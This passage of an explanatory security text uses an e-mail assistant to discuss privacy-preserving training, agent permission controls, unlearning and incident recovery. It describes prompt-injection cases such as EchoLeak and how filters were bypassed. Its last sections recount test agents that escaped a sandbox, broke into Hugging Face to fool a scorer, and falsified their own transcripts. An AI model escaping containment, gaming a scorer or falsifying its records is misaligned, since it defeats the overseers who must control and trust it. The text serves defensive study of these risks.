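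Rounding and monitoring leave whatever the model has memorised in place. *Differential privacy* limits how much the training can depend on any single record. Let D and D′ be two training sets that are identical except that one of them lacks a particular record. Let M(D) be the model that results from training on D, which varies from run to run because training uses random numbers. The training is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every such pair and every set *S* of possible models,

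P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε · P(M(D′) ∈ S) + δ

Including the record can multiply the probability of any result by at most e^ε, apart from a tiny allowance δ. Smaller values of ε give stronger privacy.

This definition directly limits membership inference. Let *S* be the set of models for which the attacker would say "this record was in the training data". The left side is then the attacker's true positive rate, and the probability on the right is the false positive rate, so

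true positive rate ≤ e^ε × false positive rate + δ

An attacker who wrongly accuses many people learns little about any of them, so the limit matters most at low false positive rates. With a false positive rate of 0.1 percent and a negligible δ, it works out as follows:

| ε | Highest possible true positive rate |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.27% |
| 2 | 0.74% |
| 4 | 5.5% |
| 6 | 40% |
| 8 | No useful limit (the formula gives 298%) |

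The limit holds however many queries the attacker sends, even if the attacker has the weights and every other training record. It therefore covers attackers who ask only a few questions about one person, whom traffic monitoring misses. Real attackers usually know less and do worse than the limit allows. A model trained with ε = 8 may well resist known attacks, but the evidence for that comes from testing, not from the limit.

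Differential privacy doesn't stop anyone from copying a model's general abilities. Those abilities come from patterns shared by many records, and private training is designed to preserve such patterns.

### Clipping and noise

The usual method of private training changes how each training step uses the data:

1. Choose a batch of records at random.
2. For each record separately, calculate the gradient *g*, a list showing how the loss on that record would respond to a change in each weight.
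3. *Clip* the gradient. If its length is greater than a fixed limit *C*, shrink it to that length: g × min(1, C/‖g‖).
4. Add up the clipped gradients, add random noise with standard deviation σC to every number in the total, divide by the batch size, and adjust the weights.

Clipping prevents any record from changing the total by more than *C*, and the noise hides most of what a change of that size would reveal. Each step still leaks a little information, so software tracks the total ε over the whole training run.

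Google used this method for VaultGemma, a language model with 1 billion parameters that Sinha, Mesnard and colleagues (2025), in *VaultGemma*, describe as the largest openly released model trained privately from the start. It has ε ≤ 2 and δ ≤ 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰. With σ at about 0.61, the noise across a billion weights has a total length of roughly

0.61 × √1,000,000,000 × C ≈ 19,000 C

while a single record contributes at most *C*. The model can learn only what many records have in common, and it needs huge batches for those shared patterns to stand out from the noise. Each batch held about 518,000 sequences of 1,024 tokens. Over 100,000 steps, that comes to about 53 trillion tokens, or four passes through a 13-trillion-token dataset, which is a great deal of computation for such a small model.

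To test for memorisation, the researchers gave the model 50 tokens from each of about a million training samples and checked whether it continued with the next 50. It produced no exact or near copies, whereas every earlier Gemma model, trained without differential privacy, produced some.

### What the guarantee counts as one record

VaultGemma's guarantee protects one 1,024-token sequence, not one person or document. A long document may be split across several sequences. The same document can also appear up to seven times in the training data, although most sources repeat documents fewer than three times. The guarantee treats each copy as a separate record.

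When the same information appears in *k* sequences, the guarantee for all of them weakens to about kε. For VaultGemma, two copies give ε = 4, and the limit on the true positive rate rises from 0.74 to 5.5 percent. With three copies the limit is 40 percent, and with four there is no useful limit.

The e-mail assistant's training data would have this problem throughout, because hundreds of messages may name or discuss the same customer. To protect that customer, the company would have to treat everything about them as one record. That would leave fewer records to train on, and the noise would harm the model more. The company would also have difficulty deciding which messages concern which person.

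### What private training costs in quality

Google compared VaultGemma with Gemma 3, a model of similar size trained without differential privacy, and with OpenAI's GPT-2 from 2019. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Test | VaultGemma | Gemma 3 | GPT-2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy science questions (ARC-E) | 51.8 | 71.3 | 51.1 |
| Choosing a likely continuation (HellaSwag) | 39.1 | 61.0 | 47.9 |
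| Social situations (SIQA) | 46.2 | 49.3 | Not reported |
| Trivia (TriviaQA) | 11.2 | 39.8 | 6.0 |

The researchers describe VaultGemma as comparable to ordinary models from about five years earlier. It was clearly worse than GPT-2 at choosing a likely continuation. Some of the gap between VaultGemma and Gemma 3 may come from VaultGemma's use of the older Gemma 2 training data and recipe.

The loss is especially large for facts. *The Privacy-Hallucination Tradeoff in Differentially Private Language Models* (Ramesh, Pruthi and colleagues, 2026) checked claims in model-written encyclopaedia articles against Wikipedia. On science topics, 39.5 percent of VaultGemma's claims were correct, compared with 50.4 percent of Gemma 3's. GPT-2 scored 39.1 percent, even though the Wikipedia articles didn't exist when it was trained. A Gemma 2 model trained on the same data as VaultGemma scored 50.3 percent,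 so the training data probably doesn't explain the difference, though that model is about twice as large as VaultGemma.

Companies can also start with an ordinary model and use private training only for fine-tuning. This protects the company's own records but not those in the original training data. Ramesh and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, on about 20,000 Wikipedia articles it hadn't seen. The table shows the percentage of correct claims on two sets of topics:

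| Fine-tuning | AI topics | Science topics |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.9 | 52.1 |
| Without privacy | 37.7 | 56.1 |
| Private, ε = 16 | 33.8 | 53.6 |
| Private, ε = 8 | 31.6 | 53.5 |

Fine-tuning without differential privacy improved accuracy by four or five percentage points, and fine-tuning with it lost most or all of that gain. At ε = 8, the model was no better on AI topics than before fine-tuning, even though ε = 8 is too high to usefully limit membership inference. A language model checked accuracy and sometimes disagreed with people, but human reviewers also found more unsupported claims in the privately trained model's articles.

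A smaller experiment with invented facts suggests that a private model may need to see a fact many more times before it learns it. Without privacy, a pre-trained GPT-2 learned facts that appeared 15 times in total. At ε = 30 it needed 900 appearances, and at ε = 13 or below it learned none of the facts, even with 900. These numbers depend on the small training set, so they don't carry over to large models. Ramesh and colleagues also found that private models often state something false instead of leaving out what they failed to learn, because the noise spreads probability over more possible next words.

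Private fine-tuning may still suit the e-mail assistant, because the house style appears in thousands of messages and the assistant can look up facts in the company's files. The company would have to choose it before training, since removing a person's messages from a trained model is a separate and difficult problem.

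## Limiting what a manipulated model can do

Private training limits what the e-mail assistant can reveal about its training records, but the assistant can also search current files and send messages. An attacker who manipulates the model can use both abilities. Since neither training nor detectors reliably prevent this, designers must also consider what the attacker could do next.

OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026), a guide for companies that deploy agents, uses the term *effective blast radius* for the harm that remains possible after a company has enforced its controls. Its example is an agent that reads customer records and drafts replies. Requiring a person to approve each reply limits what the agent sends, but the agent has already read the records and might disclose them some other way. The company therefore has to limit what the agent reads as well as what it sends.

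### Controls on access and actions

*Least privilege* means giving a component only the permissions that its present task needs. When an employee asks about a supplier's delivery date, the assistant could receive access only to that supplier's messages and the purchasing folder. An attacker who takes over the model during this task can't reach the payroll files. Ordinary code has to enforce the limit, because a manipulated model may ignore one written into its instructions. But someone has to decide in advance what each kind of task needs. If the answer is in the legal department's folder, the request fails or the employee has to ask for more access.

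*Short-lived credentials* limit what a thief can do with stolen access. The assistant identifies itself to the mail server with a digital token, and OpenAI recommends tokens that expire quickly and work only for one task and one system. OpenAI also advises companies to keep credentials out of the text the model reads. A short lifetime does little against an attacker who controls the model during a task, because the assistant still holds a valid token. The company's engineers do most of the extra work, since they have to run the service that issues tokens. A long task may also stop halfway when its token expires.

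*Isolation*, which the company can use when it loads model files, also works for attachments. If the assistant opens a malicious attachment in a restricted environment, or sandbox, the attachment can damage only the sandbox. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, about its programming agent, describes sandboxing as safe but laborious. Each new ability needs its own configuration, and anything that requires network access breaks the isolation. The e-mail assistant needs the network for most of its work, so isolation suits side jobs such as opening attachments. Sandboxes can also fail, as OpenAI discovered in July 2026 when supposedly isolated agents it was testing attacked Hugging Face.

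An *allow-list for outgoing connections* blocks the assistant from contacting any address that the company hasn't approved. This may prevent an attacker from sending stolen data out of the company. Someone has to add each new supplier to the list before the assistant can contact it, which delays employees. The list can also leave a gap if an approved service forwards requests to other addresses.

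*Rate and spending caps* limit how fast the damage grows. Suppose the assistant can send at most *r* messages an hour to outsiders, each message can do at most *L* worth of harm, and the company notices the misuse after *T* hours. Then

total harm ≤ r × T × L

With a cap of 20 messages an hour, one file per message and three hours before anyone notices the attack, an attacker gets at most 60 files. The cap doesn't reduce *L*, so it won't help if the first file is the only one the attacker wants. It also slows down an employee who needs to tell 200 customers about a delay.

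The other controls can shorten *T*. As David C points out, attackers usually have to refine an attack before it works, so a log of failed tool requests may reveal one early.

Spending caps also don't stop an agent from making small payments that fall outside its task. OpenAI gives the example of an agent that processes invoices. It notices that the company's subscription to a document-signing service is about to lapse, and it tries to renew the subscription to keep working. The vendor and the amount are both within the agent's limits, but the renewal would commit the company to a contract that nobody asked for. The agent therefore also needs a rule about which kinds of payment its task includes.

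*Reversible actions* let the company undo a mistake. The assistant can save replies as drafts, move deleted messages to a recycle bin, or hold outgoing mail for ten minutes. Claude Code similarly edits files inside a project without asking, because the programmer can review and undo the edits later. These measures add some delay and use some storage. Disclosure is the main exception, because the company can't undo it once an outsider has seen a file.

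### How carefully people read confirmation requests

The usual control for actions that are hard to undo is to ask a person first. A manipulated assistant then can't send a file to a stranger without an employee's agreement, as long as the employee reads every request properly. But the requests interrupt the employee, and frequent interruptions make careful reading less likely.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 percent of the agent's permission requests. The company had earlier reported 93 percent. Most requests are harmless and even a perfect reviewer would approve them, so these high rates don't prove that users are careless. Users rejected 39 percent of Claude Code's proposed plans, which suggests that they read plans more closely than permission requests, though they may often have rejected a plan because they preferred another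 approach.

Better evidence comes from an experiment in which 1,053 paid testers worked on programming tasks in a test environment. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6 percent) refused it. Testers caught about 17 percent of the dangerous commands early in a session, but about 5 percent after 50 or more requests.

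Anthropic also gave the commands to an automated classifier that checks each action before it runs. The classifier blocked 937 of them (89 percent), including 800 that the testers had approved. The testers blocked only six that the classifier had allowed, so requiring approval from both would have stopped 943 commands, hardly more than the classifier alone.

The testers had less reason to be careful than people working on their own projects, and Anthropic published the results to support making the classifier the default. Obviously dangerous commands may also be easier for a classifier to catch than those that come up in real use. In the company's earlier test on 52 real actions that went beyond what the user wanted, the classifier missed 17 percent. Anthropic acknowledged then that switching to the classifier is arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully.

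Some evidence also comes from real use. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3 percent of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user hadn't explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 percent of those using the classifier. But users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and a model graded the sessions.

An outside test of prompt injection is less informative about the classifier because almost no attacks succeeded even without it. The average success rate against three Claude models was 0.09 percent with the classifier off and zero with it on.

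One feature of the classifier's design would suit the e-mail assistant. The classifier processes the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but not the web pages or files the agent has read. An injected instruction therefore can't reach the classifier directly, although it can still lead the agent to propose a harmful action that looks normal.

The company could use such a checker for routine actions and keep human confirmation for a few important ones. Ordinary code should write each confirmation request and include the actual recipient and attachments, since a manipulated model could describe the action misleadingly.

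### Three rules for combining permissions

A designer who reviews permissions one at a time can miss dangerous combinations. Three published rules try to prevent this.

David C quotes a rule from an online discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista: a model that processes somebody's information should have no more privileges than that person. The rule is easy to remember, but taken literally it would stop the assistant in the example from doing the task it was built for. If an employee asks whether the delivery date in a supplier's message fits the contract, the model has only the supplier's privileges once it has read the message, so it can't search the company's files.

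*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) warns against combining access to private data, exposure to untrusted content and a way to send data out. An agent with all three can follow an attacker's instruction to find private data and send it to the attacker. Removing any one of the three prevents the theft. The assistant could therefore compare the supplier's date with the contract if it couldn't send anything out afterwards. This restriction would also stop it from replying to the supplier with information from the company's files.

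Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends this warning to other kinds of harm. Within one session, an agent should have at most two of these properties:

- It processes untrusted inputs.
- It has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- It can change something or communicate with the outside.

An agent that needs all three must be supervised, through human approval or another reliable check. Suppose the supplier announces a new delivery date and the assistant enters it in the company's order system. No data leaves the company, so Willison's warning doesn't apply. But a stranger could disrupt orders the same way, and Meta's rule doesn't allow the assistant to make the change without supervision.

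| Task for the assistant | Privileges drop to the writer's | Willison's warning | Meta's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise a supplier's message for an employee | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Compare the date in the message with the contract | Forbidden | Allowed if nothing can leave | Allowed if the assistant can't send or change anything |
| Enter the new date in the order system | Forbidden | Allowed if nothing can leave | Needs approval |
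| Reply with information from the company's files | Forbidden | Forbidden | Needs approval |

Meta applies its rule to its own example, an e-mail agent. The agent could read only messages from trusted senders, but then it couldn't help with new customers, and an attacker might break into a trusted sender's account. It could work without private data, but then it couldn't answer questions about the company's files. Or it could write only to trusted recipients and have a person check everything else. Only the last option is practical for the company's assistant, because employees want it to read strangers' mail and search the files.

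Permissions can also change during a session. In Meta's example, an agent starts with internet access but no private data, then permanently loses the ability to communicate externally before it opens internal systems. The e-mail assistant could lose its ability to send mail after reading a supplier's message and before opening the contract. CaMeL's policy checks are more precise because they restrict individual values rather than the whole assistant.

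To follow either Willison's warning or Meta's rule, the designer must know what reaches the model. Counting properties by session doesn't help if the assistant saves a note from a stranger's message and reads it in a later session that has more permissions. OpenAI lists this kind of lasting influence among the failures companies should test for.

I find it harder to be confident about the approval step in Meta's rule.

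Meta warns that users may approve requests blindly, and the experiment with paid testers suggests that they often will. The rule protects much better when the designer removes one of the properties than when an employee must approve the combination.

### EchoLeak: four controls that failed in sequence

In January 2025, researchers at the security company Aim Security told Microsoft that a single e-mail could make Microsoft 365 Copilot leak a company's data. Copilot resembles the assistant in the running example and answers employees' questions from their mail, files and chats. The flaw, CVE-2025-32711, became known as EchoLeak. The attack worked when the victim asked Copilot a question that led it to retrieve the message, even if the victim hadn't opened the message or clicked on anything.

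Reddy and Gujral (2025), in *EchoLeak*, reconstruct the attack from published material. It got past these controls:

| Control | What it was meant to stop | Why it failed |
|---|---|---|
| Injection classifier | Hidden instructions reaching the model | The message read like an ordinary request to an employee |
| Removal of outside links from answers | Data leaving through a link | The filter didn't recognise every way of writing a link |
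| Browser's list of approved sites | The browser loading images from unknown sites | An approved Microsoft service would fetch content from other sites |
| References to sources | Employees not knowing what an answer relied on | The message got Copilot to leave out the reference |

Copilot had no tool for sending e-mail, so a review of its tools might have concluded that it couldn't send data out. The leak happened when the employee's browser tried to load an image mentioned in the answer. Willison considers EchoLeak another example of the three-part danger he warned about. It also shows that designers have to look for outgoing channels in the program that displays the answer as well as in the model's tools. One precaution Meta suggests for an AI travel agent is to open only web addresses from trusted sources, never ones the agent composed.

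The controls made the attack harder. *Breaking down 'EchoLeak', the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Ravia, 2025), the discoverers' own account, describes earlier versions that needed the employee to click a link or accept an invitation. The researchers kept looking until they found a version that needed neither. That version could have leaked anything in the text Copilot was working with, including chat history and retrieved files.

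Microsoft began work on a fix by April and deployed the full version on its own servers in May, before the flaw became public on 11 June. Reddy and Gujral write that Copilot now strips the troublesome links and embedded images from outside content. Microsoft also reportedly added options to exclude outside messages from some answers. Willison observes that vendors usually fix such flaws by closing the outgoing channel. The reported options go further by separating outside text from private data.

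Microsoft says no customers were affected, but Ravia knows of no administrator setting that customers could have used to prevent the attack. A company that buys an assistant can apply least privilege only if the vendor provides the necessary settings. Ravia's employer sells protection against such attacks and so has an interest in stressing this gap. However, Microsoft's decision to add options suggests the gap was real.

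Reddy and Gujral propose that an assistant should answer from internal sources by default and include outside messages only when the user asks for them. They ran no tests, but the reasoning is sound for users who haven't asked for outside messages, because the attack couldn't work unless the message reached the model. It would give less protection to an employee who asks about a supplier's message, because the assistant would then have to read it.

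### A break-in that permissions contained

Hamsen, Serrania and Tafani-Dereeper, in *When an AI agent came knocking*, describe an attack on the software company Datadog on 27 February 2026. An account called hackerbot-claw, which claimed to be an AI agent, submitted changes to one of Datadog's public code repositories. An automated workflow ran part of one submission as a command. The cause was an ordinary programming flaw rather than a manipulated model, but in both cases the potential harm depends on what the attacker can do with the permissions of the compromised system.

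The workflow could write to the repository, and the attacker used this to add a separate branch with a harmless change. Company-wide rules prevented the workflow from altering the main version of the code or the labels that mark releases. Automated workflows also couldn't create or approve requests to merge code, and the attacker had no access to critical secrets. Datadog fixed the workflow about 11 hours after the first submission.

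Datadog's detector had flagged that submission within a minute, but this didn't stop the attacker from trying again 18 minutes later and running code. The permissions limited the consequences of the break-in.

Later the same morning, the attacker tried prompt injection on another Datadog workflow, in which Claude sorts incoming bug reports. Claude recognised the attempt and continued with its task. Hamsen and colleagues say that even a successful injection couldn't have reached sensitive secrets or inserted code, but this wasn't tested because the injection failed.

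Other targets fared worse. The security company StepSecurity reports that hackerbot-claw ran code in at least six of the repositories it attacked and stole an access token with write permissions. According to Hackread's *AI Bot Hackerbot-Claw Targets Microsoft, DataDog and CNCF GitHub Repos*, the bot also compromised Aqua Security's Trivy project and deleted software releases. The projects differed in more than their permissions, so the comparison doesn't isolate their effect, but Datadog's restrictions are designed to prevent damage like the deletion of releases.

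### When the answer itself does the harm

Limiting a model's permissions can't help if the attacker only wants it to give a particular answer. David C gives the example of a recruitment system that uses a model to score CVs. A candidate hides an instruction in a CV, and the model recommends an interview. This attack can work even if the model has no tools and no access to other files, because the candidate only wants to change the score, which the model has to be able to give.

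Removing a model's network access doesn't make a medical assistant's wrong diagnosis less harmful to someone who acts on it, or a chatbot's instructions for making a weapon less useful to an attacker. Meta says its rule is not meant to prevent misinformation or help for attackers. Protection against such answers has to come from the model's training, checks on its output, or people who verify the answer independently. David C advises that a system that can't tolerate the remaining risk may not be a good use for a language model.

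### Why permissions tend to grow

Every restriction blocks some useful work, and users who run into one often try to remove it. Anthropic reports that by June 2026, 49.5 percent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule letting some commands run without confirmation. Many of these rules were broad enough to allow almost any command, and the share of users with such a rule was growing by about one percentage point a week. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks switched off.

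These users are mostly programmers, who may be more willing than office staff to change such settings. But the e-mail assistant would create similar pressure. Employees who have to approve each reply will ask for exceptions for regular customers, and a department that keeps requesting access to another department's folder will eventually get it permanently. The company can slow this down by setting expiry dates for exceptions and removing unused permissions.

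Meta acknowledges that its rule is difficult to apply to background tasks, where asking a person for approval is disruptive or ineffective. For example, an assistant that answers customers' mail overnight needs to read strangers' messages, consult private files and send replies while nobody is awake to approve the replies.

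## Recovering after a successful attack

An assistant that answers email overnight can send out the wrong files for hours before an employee notices. The company then has to identify and contain the attack, restore what it damaged, fix the weakness and tell the people affected. Backups and patches handle much of the recovery for ordinary software, but they help less when the faulty part is a trained model.

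### Noticing an attack that breaks nothing

A break-in to ordinary software often leaves evidence, such as a changed file or an unfamiliar account, but prompt injection may leave neither. If a supplier's message makes an e-mail assistant send a contract to a stranger, the model's weights are the same afterwards, every program ran as written, and the sent message looks like any other. Poisoning changes the weights, but nobody can recognise the damage by reading them. An odd answer may be the result of an attack or just an ordinary mistake.

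To reconstruct an attack, the company needs records of the text the model received, the model's output, every tool request with its result, and the exact version of the model. Running the same message again may not repeat the failure, because language models usually choose their tokens partly at random. Ordinary code should write the records somewhere the assistant can't change them. Because the records contain a second copy of confidential mail, keeping them longer helps investigators but also increases the amount of mail a thief could steal.

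### Switching the model off

Engineers can usually contain an attack fastest by restricting what the assistant can do, without changing the model. For example, they can cancel its access tokens or turn off its ability to send mail while employees continue to use its search. If the attack came from a malicious message, they also have to remove that message from the mailbox, the search index and any notes the assistant saved. Otherwise the attack may start again when an employee asks a related question.

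If nobody can confine the problem this way, the operator can withdraw the whole model from service. Claude Fable 5 went offline in June 2026, when the US government restricted access over a jailbreak that Anthropic considered minor. It returned about two weeks later with a new detector for that technique. The return was quick partly because training a detector takes much less time than training a new model. Customers still lost the model's legitimate uses in the meantime, so a company that relies on an assistant needs another way to get the work done during a withdrawal.

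Withdrawal works only on copies that the operator controls. A company can cancel a stolen password because its server checks the password each time, but a thief can run stolen model weights on their own computers without any such check. The thief also avoids the developer's filters and traffic monitoring, and can train away the model's refusals. Similarly, the publisher of openly released weights can delete the file and post a corrected version, but copies people have already downloaded keep working. In either case, the developer can still cancel any passwords the model may have memorised and warn others about what the model can do.

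### When an earlier version helps

Restoring a backup of a model helps only if the backup lacks the flaw. Suppose a company fine-tunes its assistant every month, poisoned messages enter the training data in March, and someone discovers the trigger in June. The February version is safe from this attack. The company can check this by trying the trigger on each saved version, which is much easier than searching for an unknown backdoor. Going back to February discards three months of legitimate training, which the company can repeat if it kept the data and can remove the poisoned part.

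Rolling back to an earlier version wouldn't remove a backdoor in the vendor's original model, because every version the company had made would contain it. Rolling back doesn't help against prompt injection either, since older models are often easier to fool. In Anthropic's test of injections, for example, attackers succeeded more than twice as often against Opus 4.8 as against Opus 5.

### Filters, fine-tuning and retraining

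If no earlier version is good enough, the developer has to repair the current one. The times in this table are rough estimates for a large language model. A small classifier may take only minutes to retrain.

| Repair | Likely time | What it leaves behind | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add or update a filter | Hours to weeks | The weakness in the model itself | More false alarms, some added computation |
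| Fine-tune on examples of the attack | Days to weeks | Wordings the examples don't cover | Possible changes in unrelated behaviour |
| Retrain without the harmful data | Weeks to months | Weaknesses that didn't come from that data | High cost, and a new model to test from the start |

A filter is usually the sensible first repair because the developer can install it quickly and remove it if it causes trouble. But it protects only the programs that run it, so the old attack still works if a department calls the model through a program that skips the filter.

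Fine-tuning changes the model itself, so every copy of the updated model includes the repair. It can also undo earlier repairs, so developers keep old attacks and run them again after each change, although these tests cover only the recorded attacks. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), about the safeguards for its model GPT-6 Astra, describes repeating tests for every jailbreak found in its earlier testing.

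Retraining is the most thorough repair for poisoning, provided that someone has identified the poisoned data. It does little for prompt injection, which doesn't depend on poisoned data.

### Exact unlearning

*Machine unlearning* means removing the influence of particular training examples from a finished model. A company may need it because the examples were poisoned, or because a customer has asked the company to delete their data. With M(D) again standing for the model that training on the data D produces, an unlearning method U is *exact* if, for a removed example x and every set S of possible models,

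P(U(M(D), x) ∈ S) = P(M(D without x) ∈ S)

The result has to be indistinguishable from a model that never saw the example. Retraining from scratch meets this definition but wastes most of the earlier work. In 2021 Lucas Bourtoule and colleagues published a cheaper method called SISA, short for sharded, isolated, sliced and aggregated training:

1. Divide the training examples at random into equal parts, called shards, and record where each example went.
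2. Train a separate model on each shard. Add the shard's data in smaller slices, and save a copy of the model before each new slice.
3. Answer questions by combining the models' answers, for example by a vote.
4. To remove an example, go back to the copy saved just before its slice and repeat the training from there without it.

With 20 shards, one deletion affects one model, so the company retrains on at most 5 percent of the data. Slicing reduces the retraining further, but only modestly. Deleting an example from the first slice means repeating all of that shard's training, and the later stages take the longest because they use more data. With ten slices and the same number of passes at each stage, an average deletion repeats about 70 percent of the shard's training.

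Several deletions soon spread across the shards. A given shard escapes one random deletion with probability 19/20, and k independent ones with probability (19/20)^k. The average number of affected shards is therefore

20 × (1 − (19/20)^k)

| Random deletions | Shards affected, on average | Share of the data in those shards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 5% |
| 5 | 4.5 | 23% |
| 20 | 12.8 | 64% |
| 100 | 19.9 | 99% |

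Retraining after each of 20 requests would process as much data as a complete retraining (20 × 5 percent). Handling the requests in one batch would save about a third of that processing, but the people who made them would have to wait.

Bourtoule and colleagues measured smaller speedups than one would expect from the 5 percent figure. SISA was 4.63 times as fast as full retraining on shopping records, 2.45 times on photographs of house numbers, and 1.36 times on ImageNet. More shards would make each deletion faster, but each model would learn from less data, which also limits voting as a defence against poisoning.

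Assigning data to shards at random is a poor choice if the company expects to remove poisoned data. In experiments by Souly and colleagues, 250 documents were enough to create a backdoor. That many documents would almost certainly reach all 20 shards, so the company would have to retrain every model. If it kept all messages from one sender in the same shard, removing a malicious sender would affect only one model. Like voting, sharding suits a small classifier better than a large language model, and developers seldom want to run 20 language models for each answer.

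### What approximate unlearning leaves in a language model

Developers of language models therefore mostly use *approximate* unlearning, which adjusts the finished model without repeating its training. A simple version looks for weights that minimise

L_keep(θ) − λ L_forget(θ)

where L_keep is the loss on text the model should still handle well, L_forget is the loss on the text it should forget, and λ sets the balance between them. Another method, RMU, scrambles the model's activations when it processes the unwanted subject. Afterwards the model answers questions about that subject badly, but this could mean either that the knowledge is gone or that the model no longer uses it.

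In 2024 Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger found a way to test whether unlearning removes knowledge from a model or only hides it. They took sets of facts where knowing some doesn't help anyone guess the others, and applied unlearning to all of them. Then they fine-tuned the model on part of each set and tested it on the rest. If unlearning had removed the knowledge, this training couldn't have brought back the facts it left out. For information from the models' original training, fine-tuning recovered 88 percent of the accuracy the models had before unlearning.

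Jakub Łucki and colleagues reported in 2024 that fine-tuning on ten examples unrelated to the hazardous subjects restored most of the abilities that the unlearning method RMU had supposedly removed. Zhiwei Zhang and colleagues recovered supposedly forgotten knowledge without fine-tuning, by rounding the weights to four bits each, a routine way to make a model smaller. For unlearning methods designed to preserve the model's other abilities, the share of this knowledge that remained rose from 21 to 83 percent after rounding. They attribute this to the methods changing the weights so little that rounding often cancels the change.

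Leaving the data out from the start works much better. In 2025 Kyle O'Brien and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data for models with 6.9 billion parameters. The models resisted up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the subject, though they could still use such information when it was in the prompt. All these experiments used fairly small models by current standards, and newer unlearning methods may do better. But asking the repaired model questions clearly isn't enough to test whether the repair worked.

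How much this matters depends on who can train the model further. A thief with the weights can, but customers of a hosted model may be unable to. The company behind the e-mail assistant could also undo its own repair by accident, because it fine-tunes the model every month and may compress it to save money. It should repeat its unlearning tests each time it fine-tunes or compresses the model.

### OpenAI's agents and Hugging Face

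In July 2026 OpenAI was testing whether two of its models could turn security flaws into working attacks, using a test called ExploitGym. The models were GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and both ran without the safeguards it uses for customers. They worked in isolated environments but could fetch software through an internal package server. The models used this server to reach the internet and then broke into Hugging Face.

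The timeline comes mainly from the technical report that OpenAI published on 26 August, along with its later statements:

| Date in 2026 | What happened |
|---|---|
| 27 June | A monitoring tool flags scanning inside OpenAI's research network. Responders trace it to ExploitGym, but on-call staff advise that the test needn't stop |
| 4–7 July | Agents overload the package server. OpenAI finds that they had taken control of it, rebuilds it, blocks the flaw and resumes its cyber tests |
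| 8 July | Agents reach the internet through the rebuilt server and set up a new message board on it |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face's production systems |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses an attack by autonomous agents of unknown origin |
| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to begin stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI links its agents to the attack and informs Hugging Face |
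| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its role publicly |
| 23–29 July | OpenAI locks away the research model's weights, stops its training, and finds one more copy still in use |
| 18 August | OpenAI announces that it has paused some training for two weeks. Its largest planned run remains on hold |
| 28 August | OpenAI restarts the large run |

The alert on 27 June came two weeks before the attack on Hugging Face. OpenAI's staff had also seen agents using the message board and reaching forbidden parts of the internet in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) describes these as signals that the company missed or failed to act on. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could have triggered an earlier response, and that the leaders responsible for incident response didn't see the significance of the agents' communication.

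Under OpenAI's new rule, responders to the most serious alerts are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish conclusively within 30 minutes that the alarm is false. OpenAI also claims that its current monitoring of the models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in. That is plausible, but the team let the test continue after an alert in June, so the rule may matter more than the earlier warning.

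Hugging Face's own recovery followed the conventional pattern. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) reports that the company fixed the flaws that had let the attackers in, rebuilt the affected machines, replaced stolen credentials and informed the police. It used language models to sort through more than 17,000 recorded actions in hours instead of the usual days. Filters on the commercial models it tried first blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator's copy of an attack from an attacker's. Hugging Face switched to GLM-5.2, an openly available model, on its own computers. A company that plans to use a model this way should test it on old attack records beforehand.

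OpenAI and Hugging Face first spoke without realising they were dealing with the same incident. After the disclosure, OpenAI asked Hugging Face, as a customer, whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026) dates this contact to 16 July, while OpenAI's later report gives 17 July. On 20 July, OpenAI reported credentials it had found in its own investigation and asked Hugging Face to revoke them. Hugging Face had already revoked two of them after the attack.

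### When the learned component is the attacker

In Sommerville's scheme, an attacker exploits a weakness in the system, usually from outside. In this case, the attacker was a learned component that OpenAI was testing, and no person had told it to attack anyone. This helps explain why the repairs made in early July failed.

OpenAI had treated the package server as the faulty part. It replaced the server, removed the shared password and blocked the known flaw, all reasonable steps against an outside intruder. But it then gave the same kind of agents access to the new server, and within about a day the agents had found another way out.

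The research model's training probably made this more likely. The earlier message board and the unintended internet access were available while it trained. OpenAI found that training had sometimes rewarded the model for cheating and for exploring systems outside its task, and that both became more common over time. Rebuilding a server doesn't change what the model has learned. An earlier copy of the model might have behaved better, but to choose one, OpenAI would have needed to know when the habit began. It discovered the pattern only by searching old training records after the attack.

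*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), a study for the research organisations METR and Redwood Research, found that roughly 1,200 agents used the second message board and about 700 of them took part in the attack. Many of the agents had tasks that were impossible to solve as intended. The agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the test's automatic scorer worked so that they could fool it.

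Some agents also tried to falsify the record of their own actions. Wijk and colleagues found small falsified passages in roughly 7 percent of the transcripts they checked, apparently meant to deceive the scorer rather than human investigators. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed altered the logs its graders and monitors rely on. Investigators still can't assume that a transcript is accurate if the agent could influence how the system wrote it.

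On 13 July, agents stole the key that the package server used to sign administrators' credentials. Six days later, agents running a different internal model found the key material that the earlier agents had left in the server's storage and used it to make themselves administrators again. Deleting the accounts the agents had created wouldn't have kept them out while the key remained valid. OpenAI removed 22 such accounts on 20 July and later removed the package server from this research environment.

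Containing the model took longer than containing the server. OpenAI reported on 23 July that it had shut down all work with the research model's family and locked the weights. Two days later it stopped training and using models derived from the research model, and on 29 July it found another saved version still running. Developers save many versions of a model during training and may use one model to train others, so they need a complete list of these versions and derived models before they can shut a model down.

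### Returning to work after the attack

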